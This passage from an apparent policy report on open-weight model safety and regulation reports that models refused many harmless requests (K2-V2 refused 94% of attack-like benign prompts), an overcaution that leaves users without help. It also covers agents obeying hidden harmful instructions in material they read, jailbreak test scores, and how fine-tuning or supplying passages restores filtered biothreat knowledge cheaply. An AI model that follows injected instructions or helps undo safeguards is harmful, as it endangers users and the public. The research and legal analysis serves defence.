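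In *OLMo* (2024), the paper on its first model, Ai2 used the marginal-risk argument to justify open release. It accepted that people might misuse the model, but argued that comparable models were already available under permissive licences, so a stricter licence would not remove the overall risk.

### K2 Horizon's results

*K2-Horizon* describes by far the largest set of safety tests of the four. Each model answered 16,458 prompts without access to tools, and GPT-5.6 Terra graded the answers. The flagship averaged 0.976 out of 1 on refusing plainly harmful requests and 0.918 on jailbreaks. Among the plainly harmful requests, it scored lowest on those for help with cyberattacks, at 0.760. The K2 Team warns that the scores are probably optimistic, because the prompts were fixed and no attacker adapted to the model's replies.

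Higher refusal scores are not always better, because a cautious model can also refuse harmless requests. K2-V2, the predecessor of MBZUAI's K2 Horizon, resisted jailbreaks more reliably than K2 Horizon, but Ai2 found that it also refused 94% of harmless requests written to resemble attacks. K2 Horizon is less cautious but still refused about half of the hardest harmless prompts.

The results were much worse when the K2 Team gave the model a browser, a file system and other tools in a sealed environment. GPT-4o judged most of the attempts.

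| Share of attempts with no meaningful harmful help | K2 Horizon | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests (194 tasks) | 66.0% | 77.3% | 74.7% |
| Harmful instructions hidden in material the agent reads (40 tasks) | 37.5% | 55.0% | 40.0% |
| All harmful tasks (254) | 58.3% | 71.6% | 65.4% |

K2 Horizon fully refused only one of the 40 tasks with hidden instructions. It refused 30% of malicious file-system tasks, compared with 85% for GLM-5.2. The K2 Team calls this pattern "shallow safety", meaning that the model recognises the vocabulary of an attack but not a harmful action described in ordinary words. Publishing these results was useful, even though they reflect badly on MBZUAI. GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four models tested, which fits poorly with the idea that commercial developers in China are the careless ones.

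Still, these tests mostly measure which requests K2 Horizon will comply with. An assessment of dangerous capability would measure how much help the model could give after someone had removed its refusals, and compare that with other available models. The timing was also poor. MBZUAI did not mention safety testing when it launched the models on 3 September, and these results came out only with the technical report in November.

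*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published the same month by the American AI company Reflection, describes more extensive testing. Reflection hired the security firm Irregular to test its Beam model on private hacking challenges. Beam's average success rates on individual types of task ranged from 43% to 60%, but it completed none of the longer scenarios. Irregular concluded that the model did not materially change the cyber threat. Reflection also paid for 1,500 hours of red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, on subjects that included biological and chemical weapons. It used failures from the early rounds to train the model, which a developer can't do if it tests only at the end.

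### Nous Research on refusals

Nous Research treats most refusals as a fault. For its Hermes 4 models it built RefusalBench, a 32-category set of 166 prompts that leading models usually decline to answer. In *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), answering raises a model's score, and refusing earns credit in only three categories (harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm), which do not include biological weapons or cyberattacks.

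Hermes 4 scored 57.1 with reasoning switched on, the highest of the models shown. Grok 4 scored 51.3, GPT-5 11.3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b 5.6. OpenAI's open-weight model refused nearly everything on the list, so a developer can publish weights without sharing Nous's view.

There is a reasonable case for Nous's approach, since refusals in an open-weight model inconvenience honest users and do little to stop an attacker who can fine-tune it. But most people who misuse a model are probably not prepared to retrain it, and with Hermes they don't need to. RefusalBench measures only whether the model answers, so a high score doesn't show that the answers would help anyone do harm.

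A requirement that models refuse more requests would conflict directly with what Nous is trying to build. Nous might still be able to meet a requirement to leave certain knowledge out of its models, because a model can lack the information to answer a question without being trained to refuse it.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered the data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a developer can create that kind of ignorance on purpose. Their target was the knowledge covered by WMDP's biology questions, a harmless stand-in for information that could help someone make a biological weapon. They filtered the training data in two stages:

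1. A program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from relevant scientific papers. Documents with fewer than two of the terms went straight into the training set. About 92% of the main training documents passed this way.
2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated whether each contained the unwanted knowledge.

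In a test that included ordinary web pages, the word search alone caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, they removed every document that the word search flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage and 9.4% in a final stage of more carefully chosen text. The "weak filter" model had the same main stage, but in the final stage they kept flagged documents that the classifier rated harmless. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so less training can't explain the differences between them.

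| Model | Biothreat questions, all options shown | Biothreat questions, each option judged alone | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The researchers had removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. When each option was judged separately, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. Their general ability barely changed. The weak filter's apparent gain comes mostly from one reading test, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model.

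They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. They also tested a version of circuit breaking that trains the model against deliberate disturbances to its internal activity. Before any tampering, both methods did slightly better than filtering when the model saw all the answer options together, and slightly worse when it judged them one at a time.

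### What happened under attack

When the researchers tried to train the knowledge back in, the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models. This matters for open models because people routinely adapt them, usually without meaning to weaken a safeguard.

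The attack still cost only about $100, based on roughly 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much and that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect suitable text to be the bottleneck, and note that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. But that sum included writing the test questions, and the papers came from PubMed, a public archive. It may be a poor guide to what an attacker would pay, especially since nobody has measured how useful a cheaper, less carefully chosen collection would be.

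Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 biology questions that an expert could answer from memory and a layperson could answer after reading a particular abstract. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking helped in this case, so combining it with filtering gave better protection than either method alone. No combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage when the two were used together.

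O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little if its user can already find the passage. This is convincing for a simple factual question, but less so for an agent that can search hundreds of papers and combine what it finds, which is the kind of work MBZUAI trained K2 Horizon to do. The models in O'Brien's study were much simpler. They handled only text, had no training as chatbots or agents, and were tested on multiple-choice questions.

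Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Earlier experiments that removed toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime. They also tried adding false biology to the training data and found no convincing benefit.

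### Experiments in 2026

Two later studies tried to remove medical knowledge, because small models can learn enough of it to measure. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. This lets the model learn from the rest of a useful article that contains a dangerous sentence.

Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents had the same effect as a thirtyfold cut in compute. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of larger models, although K2 Horizon and Apertus are much larger than any model they tested.

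Rathi and Radford also tested whether filtering a topic out of the training data leaves a model unable to recognise questions it should refuse. They trained the models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the others. The document-filtered model did badly and refused many ordinary questions too.

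The second study, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), comes from EPFL, one of the universities behind Apertus. Glarou and Jaggi filtered out the fifth of their data with the most medical content. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The next table shows how many tokens of medical fine-tuning each model needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical text.

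| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression | Gain from suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The gain from suppression grew with size, and general ability declined only slightly. The barrier remained very low in absolute terms. Fine-tuning a model with 1.03 billion parameters on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP by the usual formula, or half a minute on one H100 chip.

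Restoring a useful skill may be harder than that half-minute suggests. A model can learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers before it can answer medical questions. On such questions, the suppressed model was still worse than the document-filtered one after a longer attack. For the same reason, these token counts aren't comparable with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, which measured answers to questions. Glarou and Jaggi confirmed that token filtering lasts longer than document filtering, but they found a smaller advantage than Rathi and Radford, who used a larger model and a different share of filtered text.

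Filtering is more complicated for biological models because the excluded data is often in public archives. Arc kept certain viruses out of Evo 2's training data, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on the missing genomes can improve some of the model's dual-use abilities. The paper adds that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the exclusion. A developer could measure this by training two small models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, without producing a dangerous full-size model.

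Another objection is that the same tools can remove any kind of content. *Position* (2026) warns that filtering allows "targeted suppression of information", including historical events and viewpoints. A developer who filters a public dataset can also influence other people's models without their knowledge. This is a particular concern with fully open developers, whose datasets others reuse, and with state-owned institutes. For example, K2 Horizon's safety tests include adversarial requests about Emirati government bodies and members of the royal family, and count refusal as correct. A separate set of controversial questions about the country rewards balanced answers, and the model declined to answer 12% of the questions. Neither result shows censorship, but an outsider could not tell a biosecurity filter from a political one without seeing its rules.

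O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but withheld the documents they had removed from the training data. A fully open developer could do the same and would lose only a little of its openness.

### What a regime could ask of a small laboratory

Data filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a regime that first contacts a developer shortly before release is too late to affect it. The developer should therefore describe its filter and test it on small models before the main run starts. This also protects the developer, since Ai2 would find it much easier to fix a filter than to throw away a finished model that cost $2.75 million.

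The table estimates the cost of four requirements for a model like Olmo 3 32B.

| Requirement | Estimated cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the training data for a few named dangers | $60,000 in chip time | Users can supply the missing information |
| Test dangerous knowledge before and after trying to train it back in | Under $1,000 in chip time | Multiple-choice questions don't measure practical skill |
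| Pay outsiders for 1,500 hours of red-teaming | $150,000 at an assumed $100 an hour | Testers may miss an attack |
| Write a rule for withholding the model and name a contact for incidents | Staff time | Neither can recall downloaded copies |

The total of about $210,000 is roughly 8% of what Ai2 says it cost to train Olmo 3 32B.

O'Brien and colleagues calculate that their full two-stage filter added 0.83% to the number of operations, but the filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for a day and a half. Those 2,880 chip-hours are about 13% of what training took, if training ran at 40% of the chips' maximum speed. The chips were probably idle for much of the filtering run while ordinary processors searched the text for keywords. The study filtered 550 billion tokens. Using the same pipeline on Olmo 3's 5.8 trillion would take about 30,000 chip-hours, or $60,000 at $2 an hour, though a better-organised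 pipeline should cost less.

None of these figures includes labelled examples or expert advice, and a small laboratory would struggle to pay for both for every danger. A public body such as AISI could build the filters and test sets once and share them. For the most sensitive subjects, it could keep the text and run the fine-tuning test itself on weights that the developer sends before release. This would also prevent every laboratory from collecting its own hazardous documents.

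The filter must cover all of the developer's training data, including synthetic data. Other models generated much of K2 Horizon's training text, and such text can contain a dangerous fact that the generating model learned, even if the developer has removed every web page about it. The rule for withholding a model should also apply to checkpoints saved late in training.

The threshold for withholding a model is harder to set. If the rule compares a model with what anyone can already download, Olmo 3.1 passes easily, because Qwen 3 32B answered more of the WMDP questions correctly. An absolute limit would gain very little if it stopped Ai2 from publishing while Alibaba's model stayed online. As in the twelve-month example, it would gain more once the commercial open-weight developers hold back. If they start filtering their training data, the agreement would need to include noncommercial developers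 before their next training runs.

Models would probably retain cyber capabilities even if every developer filtered its training data. Finding a flaw in a program uses much of the same knowledge as writing or repairing code, so a filter strong enough to remove the ability to find flaws would probably also make the model worse at programming. A safety regime therefore has to rely more on testing before release and on giving defenders time to fix their systems. Agents that obey hidden instructions are a separate problem because the victim is the person running the model, who would have good reason to keep a working safeguard if the developer could supply one.

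## What frontier AI laws say about developers without revenue

None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union requires Ai2, MBZUAI or the Swiss universities to test their current models for dangerous capabilities. The testing duties begin at training compute thresholds that no noncommercial language model is known to have reached. In California and New York, most duties and nearly all penalties also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the two states, and its law has no revenue threshold.

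### California's two thresholds

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a *frontier developer*. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are the people and organisations that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it.

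Every frontier developer has four main duties, whatever its revenue:

- When it releases a model, it publishes a report with the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the developer.
- It reports a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.
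- It does not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
- It does not punish safety staff for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law.

The release report doesn't have to contain any test results. Noncommercial developers already publish most of this information with their models.

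A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year. The framework covers the developer's risk thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and security for unreleased weights. For each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally.

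Only large frontier developers face the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but face no civil penalty. Whistleblower protections cover every frontier developer, so safety staff can sue even a smaller one for retaliation and recover their legal fees.

Some of the definitions fit open models badly. One kind of incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but a developer that publishes its weights has authorised everyone to have them. The 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, and a developer may never hear about harm its model causes on somebody else's computer.

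The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook to show that the exclusion applies, but not another developer's model. Ai2 made comparisons with other developers' models when it released its first OLMo, and OpenAI did the same for gpt-oss-120b.

SB 53 doesn't define "gross revenues", so the duties of a developer that sells nothing may depend on how a court reads the term. American nonprofits report donations and grants as revenue on their tax returns. A large research university can take in more than $500 million from tuition, grants and hospital fees without earning anything from AI. If a court read the term broadly, such a university would be a large frontier developer once it trained a big enough model. If the court counted only sales, a charity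 that sold nothing would have just the four basic duties, even if it spent $1 billion on training.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions. It must consult academics and the open-source community, among others, and prefer definitions that are simple, predictable and possible for outsiders to verify. The review is supposed to keep "large frontier developer" aimed at "well-resourced" developers, so the department could recommend a test based on spending, but only the legislature can change the definition.

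Fully open developers are the easiest to check against a compute threshold, since they publish their models' parameter and training token counts. Outsiders have to guess these numbers for most closed models.

### New York's exemption for its own universities

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) closely follows SB 53 and has the same two thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, including affiliates. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Frontier developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Large frontier developers must also register with a new state office and pay a share of its costs, and their fines rise to $3 million for a repeated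 violation.

According to National Law Review, the version of New York's law signed in December 2025 measured a developer's size by its spending on computing, until Hochul negotiated a change to match California. The original threshold was $100 million. At the prices used earlier for K2 Horizon, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million to $210 million in chip time, so a nonprofit that paid for one would have had the full duties under the original wording but has only the basic ones under the final version.

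The law also exempts the Empire AI consortium, through which New York universities and research institutions share a computing centre. Accredited colleges and universities "in New York State" are exempt only to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no equivalent exemptions.

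Columbia could use this exemption, but EPFL, MBZUAI and Stanford could not. The exemption also does not cover an independent nonprofit such as Ai2, even if its work is academic. Even for Columbia, it is unclear whether academic research includes publishing weights under a licence that lets companies build products on them.

The December version attached a condition to the university exemption, but the final text has none, so a university doesn't lose the exemption by passing its model to someone else. This could leave a powerful model with no developer legally responsible for it. Both state laws define a frontier developer as someone who has trained a model with the threshold amount of computing, or intends to. If a New York university trains a model above the threshold and a company adapts it with a thousandth as much computing, the university may be exempt and the company probably doesn't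 count as a frontier developer.

RAISE covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. This hardly limits its effect on open models, since "deploy" includes making a model available for copying, and New Yorkers can download models posted publicly online.

The definition of "person" is a more important limit. It lists individuals, companies, associations and similar bodies, then ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". This clearly includes nonprofits. It probably excludes government institutes, because "other" implies that everything on the list is nongovernmental. An institute set up as a corporation would be a harder case. SB 53 uses "person" without defining it.

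### The European Union's lower threshold

The EU AI Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities and developers that charge nothing. The Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The more demanding level applies to models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

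Providers of ordinary general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases the weights and information about the model's architecture and use under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two requirements. It still has to adopt the copyright policy and publish the data summary.

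A provider loses this exemption if it makes money from the model, for example by charging for access or selling technical support. Taking users' personal data in exchange for access also counts, unless the data is used only to improve security or compatibility. Uploading a model to a public repository doesn't count by itself. K2 Horizon is slightly harder to classify because cloud companies sell access to it. MBZUAI probably keeps the exemption if it receives none of that money, but receiving a share would put the exemption at risk.

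The open-source exemption doesn't apply to a model with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with no turnover can still be fined up to €15 million.

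The duty to report incidents has been hard to apply even to companies. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and attributes some of the underreporting to uncertainty about what the duty covers. OpenAI can see how people use the models it hosts, but the developer of an open model would usually have to learn of an incident from the victim or the press.

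The Act separately exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market. Apertus and Olmo 3 don't seem to qualify after release, because their licences allow anyone to use them commercially. A university can train and study a dangerous model internally under this exemption, but the exemption doesn't cover publishing the model for general use.

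A noncommercial developer could also argue that the Act's duties don't apply to it because giving a model away is not commercial. The duties begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, which the Act defines as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. Under the Commission's general guidance on product law, nonprofits can carry out commercial activity, depending on factors such as how regularly they supply a product. An institute that publishes a new model family every year under a licence that allows business use would have a weak case.

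The main changes to the Act in 2026 concerned its rules for high-risk systems, which apply to particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. AI Central (2026) reported that a deal reached on 7 May moved the deadlines for these systems to December 2027 for standalone applications and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. For general-purpose models, the Act's own timetable allowed the Commission to impose fines from 2 August 2026.

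### Today's models under the three laws

The next table compares the earlier compute estimates with each threshold.

| Model | Share of the EU's 10²⁵ | Share of the states' 10²⁶ | EU duties | Duties under SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | 38% | 3.8% | Probably all four basic duties, from August 2027 | None |
| Apertus 70B | 63% | 6.3% | Copyright policy and data summary | None |
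| Olmo 3 32B | 11% | 1.1% | Copyright policy and data summary | None |
| K2-V2 70B | 51% | 5.1% | Copyright policy and data summary | None |
| K2 Horizon 375B-A23B | 24% | 2.4% | Copyright policy and data summary | None |

Falcon 180B's licence probably does not qualify as open source because TII restricts the model's use in hosted services. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

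None of the models reaches 10²⁵ FLOP on these estimates, but the estimates leave out the computing used to generate synthetic training data. This could matter in the EU, because the Act's preamble counts that computing. If Qwen3-32B, the larger of K2 Horizon's two main generators by active parameters, generated all 10 trillion synthetic tokens and processed another 10 trillion as source material, that would add 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. K2 Horizon's total would then be 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still well below the threshold.

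Apertus is the noncommercial model closest to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. By its developers' figure, a training run 50% larger would pass it. The Swiss allocated 9 million GPU-hours to Apertus 1.5, which could supply about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations if the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed. That allocation covers the whole project, so probably no single model received all of it. But the next Swiss model, or the one after, could be the first from a noncommercial developer to trigger the EU's testing duties.

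Some commercial open-weight models near the frontier, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, also fall below all these thresholds, so the exemption of noncommercial developers is not the largest gap in these laws. In the twelve-month example, extending the laws only to noncommercial developers would not add any delay.

The EU can deal with this gap more easily than California and New York can. The Commission may designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as having systemic risk, using criteria such as its capabilities, the quality of its training data and how many people use it. Neither state can do this for models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

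Biological models, a field where a nonprofit can realistically lead, may not be covered by these laws for a different reason. SB 53 and RAISE apply only to models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A genome model like Evo 2 might not meet that definition even if it were trained with 100 times as much computing. The Commission's test, based on text, speech, images and video, doesn't naturally include it either.

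### Three developers at 2 × 10²⁶ operations

No real noncommercial model reaches the American threshold, so the difference between the laws is easier to see with hypothetical models. Suppose three developers each train a language model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publish the weights for free. At the same prices as before, the chip time for each model would cost about $280 million to $420 million. The Swiss could train one on Alps, but the run would occupy every chip in the machine's main partition for about 18 months.

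The first developer is an American nonprofit that receives $300 million a year in donations and grants and has no parent organisation. The second is a public university outside the United States with an income of $900 million, mostly from its government and tuition. The third is a research institute with a budget of $200 million, owned by a foreign government that also owns a large oil company.

| Law | American nonprofit | Foreign public university | State institute |
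|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Basic duties, no fines | Full duties if public funding and tuition are "revenue" | Full duties because of the oil company, if the institute is a "person" |
| New York's RAISE Act | Basic duties, no fines | Not covered if it is governmental, otherwise as in California | Probably not covered |
| EU AI Act | Full systemic-risk duties | Full systemic-risk duties | Full systemic-risk duties |

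Even if donations count as revenue, the nonprofit's income is below $500 million, so neither state could fine it for failing to publish a report or disclose an incident. The EU could fine it up to €15 million, more than 5% of its annual income. If one donor controlled the nonprofit, for example by appointing its board, that donor's businesses would be affiliates. Their revenue would count toward the $500 million, which could expose the nonprofit to state fines. A large gift without control wouldn't have this effect.

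New York's academic exemption doesn't cover the university, because it is not in New York. If tuition and public funding count as revenue under California's SB 53, the university has heavier duties than a start-up that sells a similar model and earns $400 million, even though the university gives its model away. SB 53 isn't limited to models deployed in California, as MultiState notes, but the state might have trouble collecting a fine from a university with no property in America.

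The institute's obligations depend almost entirely on whether it is legally a "person". If it is, the affiliate rule immediately makes it a large developer, because it and the oil company share an owner. If it is not, neither state law applies to it. A small change in how a government sets up its laboratory could therefore determine whether the laboratory has all of the duties or none.

The institute could also claim sovereign immunity, which neither state law mentions. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects foreign governments, and organisations they mostly own, from most lawsuits in American courts. It makes an exception for commercial activity, and courts decide whether an act is commercial by its nature instead of its purpose. Businesses routinely license software, so a prosecutor could argue that the exception applies. The institute would reply that it sold nothing. The foreign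 university could make the same arguments if its government owns it.

The EU's definition of a provider names public authorities and agencies, so it avoids the argument about who is a "person". Providers based outside the EU must also appoint an EU representative before releasing a model with systemic risk. This gives regulators someone to contact, but collecting a fine from a foreign government would still be difficult.

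### The bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the Trump administration focused on removing obstacles to AI development while states kept passing their own laws. By December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

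The history of the FRONTIER Act shows how much the position of a revenue test matters. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, applied only to frontier developers with gross revenue above $50 million, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. A developer below that amount would have had no duties at all. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from July, removed revenue from the basic definition and created three tiers:

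| Tier | Training compute | Revenue over 36 months | Spending on AI over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Above 10²⁶ | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large | Above 10²⁶ | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | Above 10²⁶ | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Large developers would have to write a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. Licensed outside organisations would also assess very large developers. The basic tier covers any "entity" in interstate or foreign commerce, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). "Entity" is broader than New York's "person" because it doesn't exclude governments.

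All three hypothetical developers would probably be in the basic tier. A run costing $280 million to $420 million wouldn't bring the nonprofit or the university to $1 billion of AI spending in three years unless they also spent heavily on other AI projects. The institute might qualify as large if its government's other companies invest in AI. The July text defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that could exclude an owner that controls the institute directly.

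A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending tests to count as large. If donations aren't revenue, a charity could spend $5 billion on AI and remain in the basic tier. The July text would also let the regulator raise its thresholds but not lower them. Better training methods tend to produce the same abilities with less computing, so increasingly capable models would fall below a fixed computing threshold over time.

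One provision does fit open developers well. The July text counts releasing a model's weights as a substantial modification if the release creates the need for a new risk assessment. A developer that had offered a model only through its own servers couldn't simply reuse the old assessment when publishing the weights.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would impose the strictest control before release, because developers would need government approval for an advanced model. Prior approval suits open weights better than a power to stop a dangerous model later, since nobody can recall the copies. The Act's effect on noncommercial developers depends on the threshold for licensing. A compute threshold alone would cover all three hypothetical developers, while a $500 million revenue test would let the nonprofit publish without approval. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit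 on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had argued in September that "all companies" developing AI should be required to have independent monitors inside them. He didn't discuss universities or charities.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power over dangerous models, but gives no compute or revenue threshold. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This could be the most serious provision in any of the three bills for an open developer, because strangers run its models in ways it can't see. Like other liability, it would deter a small nonprofit only up to the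 value of its assets.

Supporters of any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to reintroduce it. The White House is moving faster than Congress, and its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

### Whether revenue is a reasonable test

The usual argument for lighter rules is that paperwork costs small developers proportionally more. SB 53's findings include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors also base its requirements on size, according to the Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The proportionally higher cost is a good reason to exempt Olmo 3. The filtering, testing and red-teaming estimated earlier would add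 about 8% to its training cost.

Cost is a much weaker reason to exempt anyone above 10²⁶ operations. The same $210,000 of safety work is about 0.15% of a training run that costs $140 million. Testing a more capable model would cost more, but even ten times as much would be only 1.5%. The compute threshold already protects small developers, and the revenue threshold also exempts organisations that can afford a run this large. The main exception would be a group that trains on donated chips and has little cash. A public testing body could help such a group more directly than an exemption.

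The burden argument also extends to rules that require developers to describe their data. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, even if they offer the model free. The June draft would have overridden this law. In answers to questions about the draft, the Office of Lori Trahan (2026) objected that the law has no size threshold and so reaches open-source developers. But Ai2 and MBZUAI already publish most of their training data, so a summary would take them little extra work. It would be harder for a small group that publishes only weights and kept poor records.

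Research freedom is a better argument for exempting universities. Scientists need to be able to train models, make mistakes and study dangerous behaviour without reporting each experiment to the state. Requiring approval before publication also raises constitutional questions in America, where a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is less clear that it protects model weights, which people can't read and mostly use to run a program.

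The EU's exemption is more precisely targeted at research than New York's. It covers any developer's research before release and ends when the developer offers the model to the public. New York's exemption depends on where the university is and may continue after publication. Much of the danger from an open model begins when other people can download it, so a research exemption should end by then.

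The main argument against all the revenue tests is that a model's ability to cause harm doesn't depend on its developer's income. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose "significant catastrophic risk" in future and need new legislation. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* applies the argument to companies, warning that the lighter tier in a federal draft would suit a heavily funded start-up with no sales yet, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. A nonprofit might never have sales, so it could stay in that tier permanently.

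When a company sells access to a closed model, its revenue roughly indicates how many people use the model, and so how much harm a fault could do. It also indicates how large a fine the company can pay. Revenue doesn't indicate how many people use a free model, because millions can download the weights without the developer earning anything.

A spending test would fit noncommercial developers better. Congress could keep the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion figure and make it sufficient regardless of the developer's revenue, or choose a lower one such as New York's original $100 million. The test would have to count donated computing at its market price. California could make a similar change through its yearly review, since a developer with $1 billion of chips is well resourced even if it has no customers. A spending test would still miss a model that has dangerous abilities but cost little to develop.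 Covering such models would require a power like the European Commission's to designate a model based on its capabilities.

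## State-owned developers in pledges and agreements between governments

A government that owns a laboratory can order it to test a model or withhold it, but would need a law to do the same with Ai2 or EleutherAI. State institutes should be the easiest noncommercial developers to bring into an agreement, because a negotiator mainly needs to persuade the owner. The record so far is poor, however. TII, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and appears never to have published the safety framework it promised. MBZUAI has signed no such pledge, and the declarations from AI summits contain almost nothing about models that state institutes release.

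### What TII and G42 promised at Seoul

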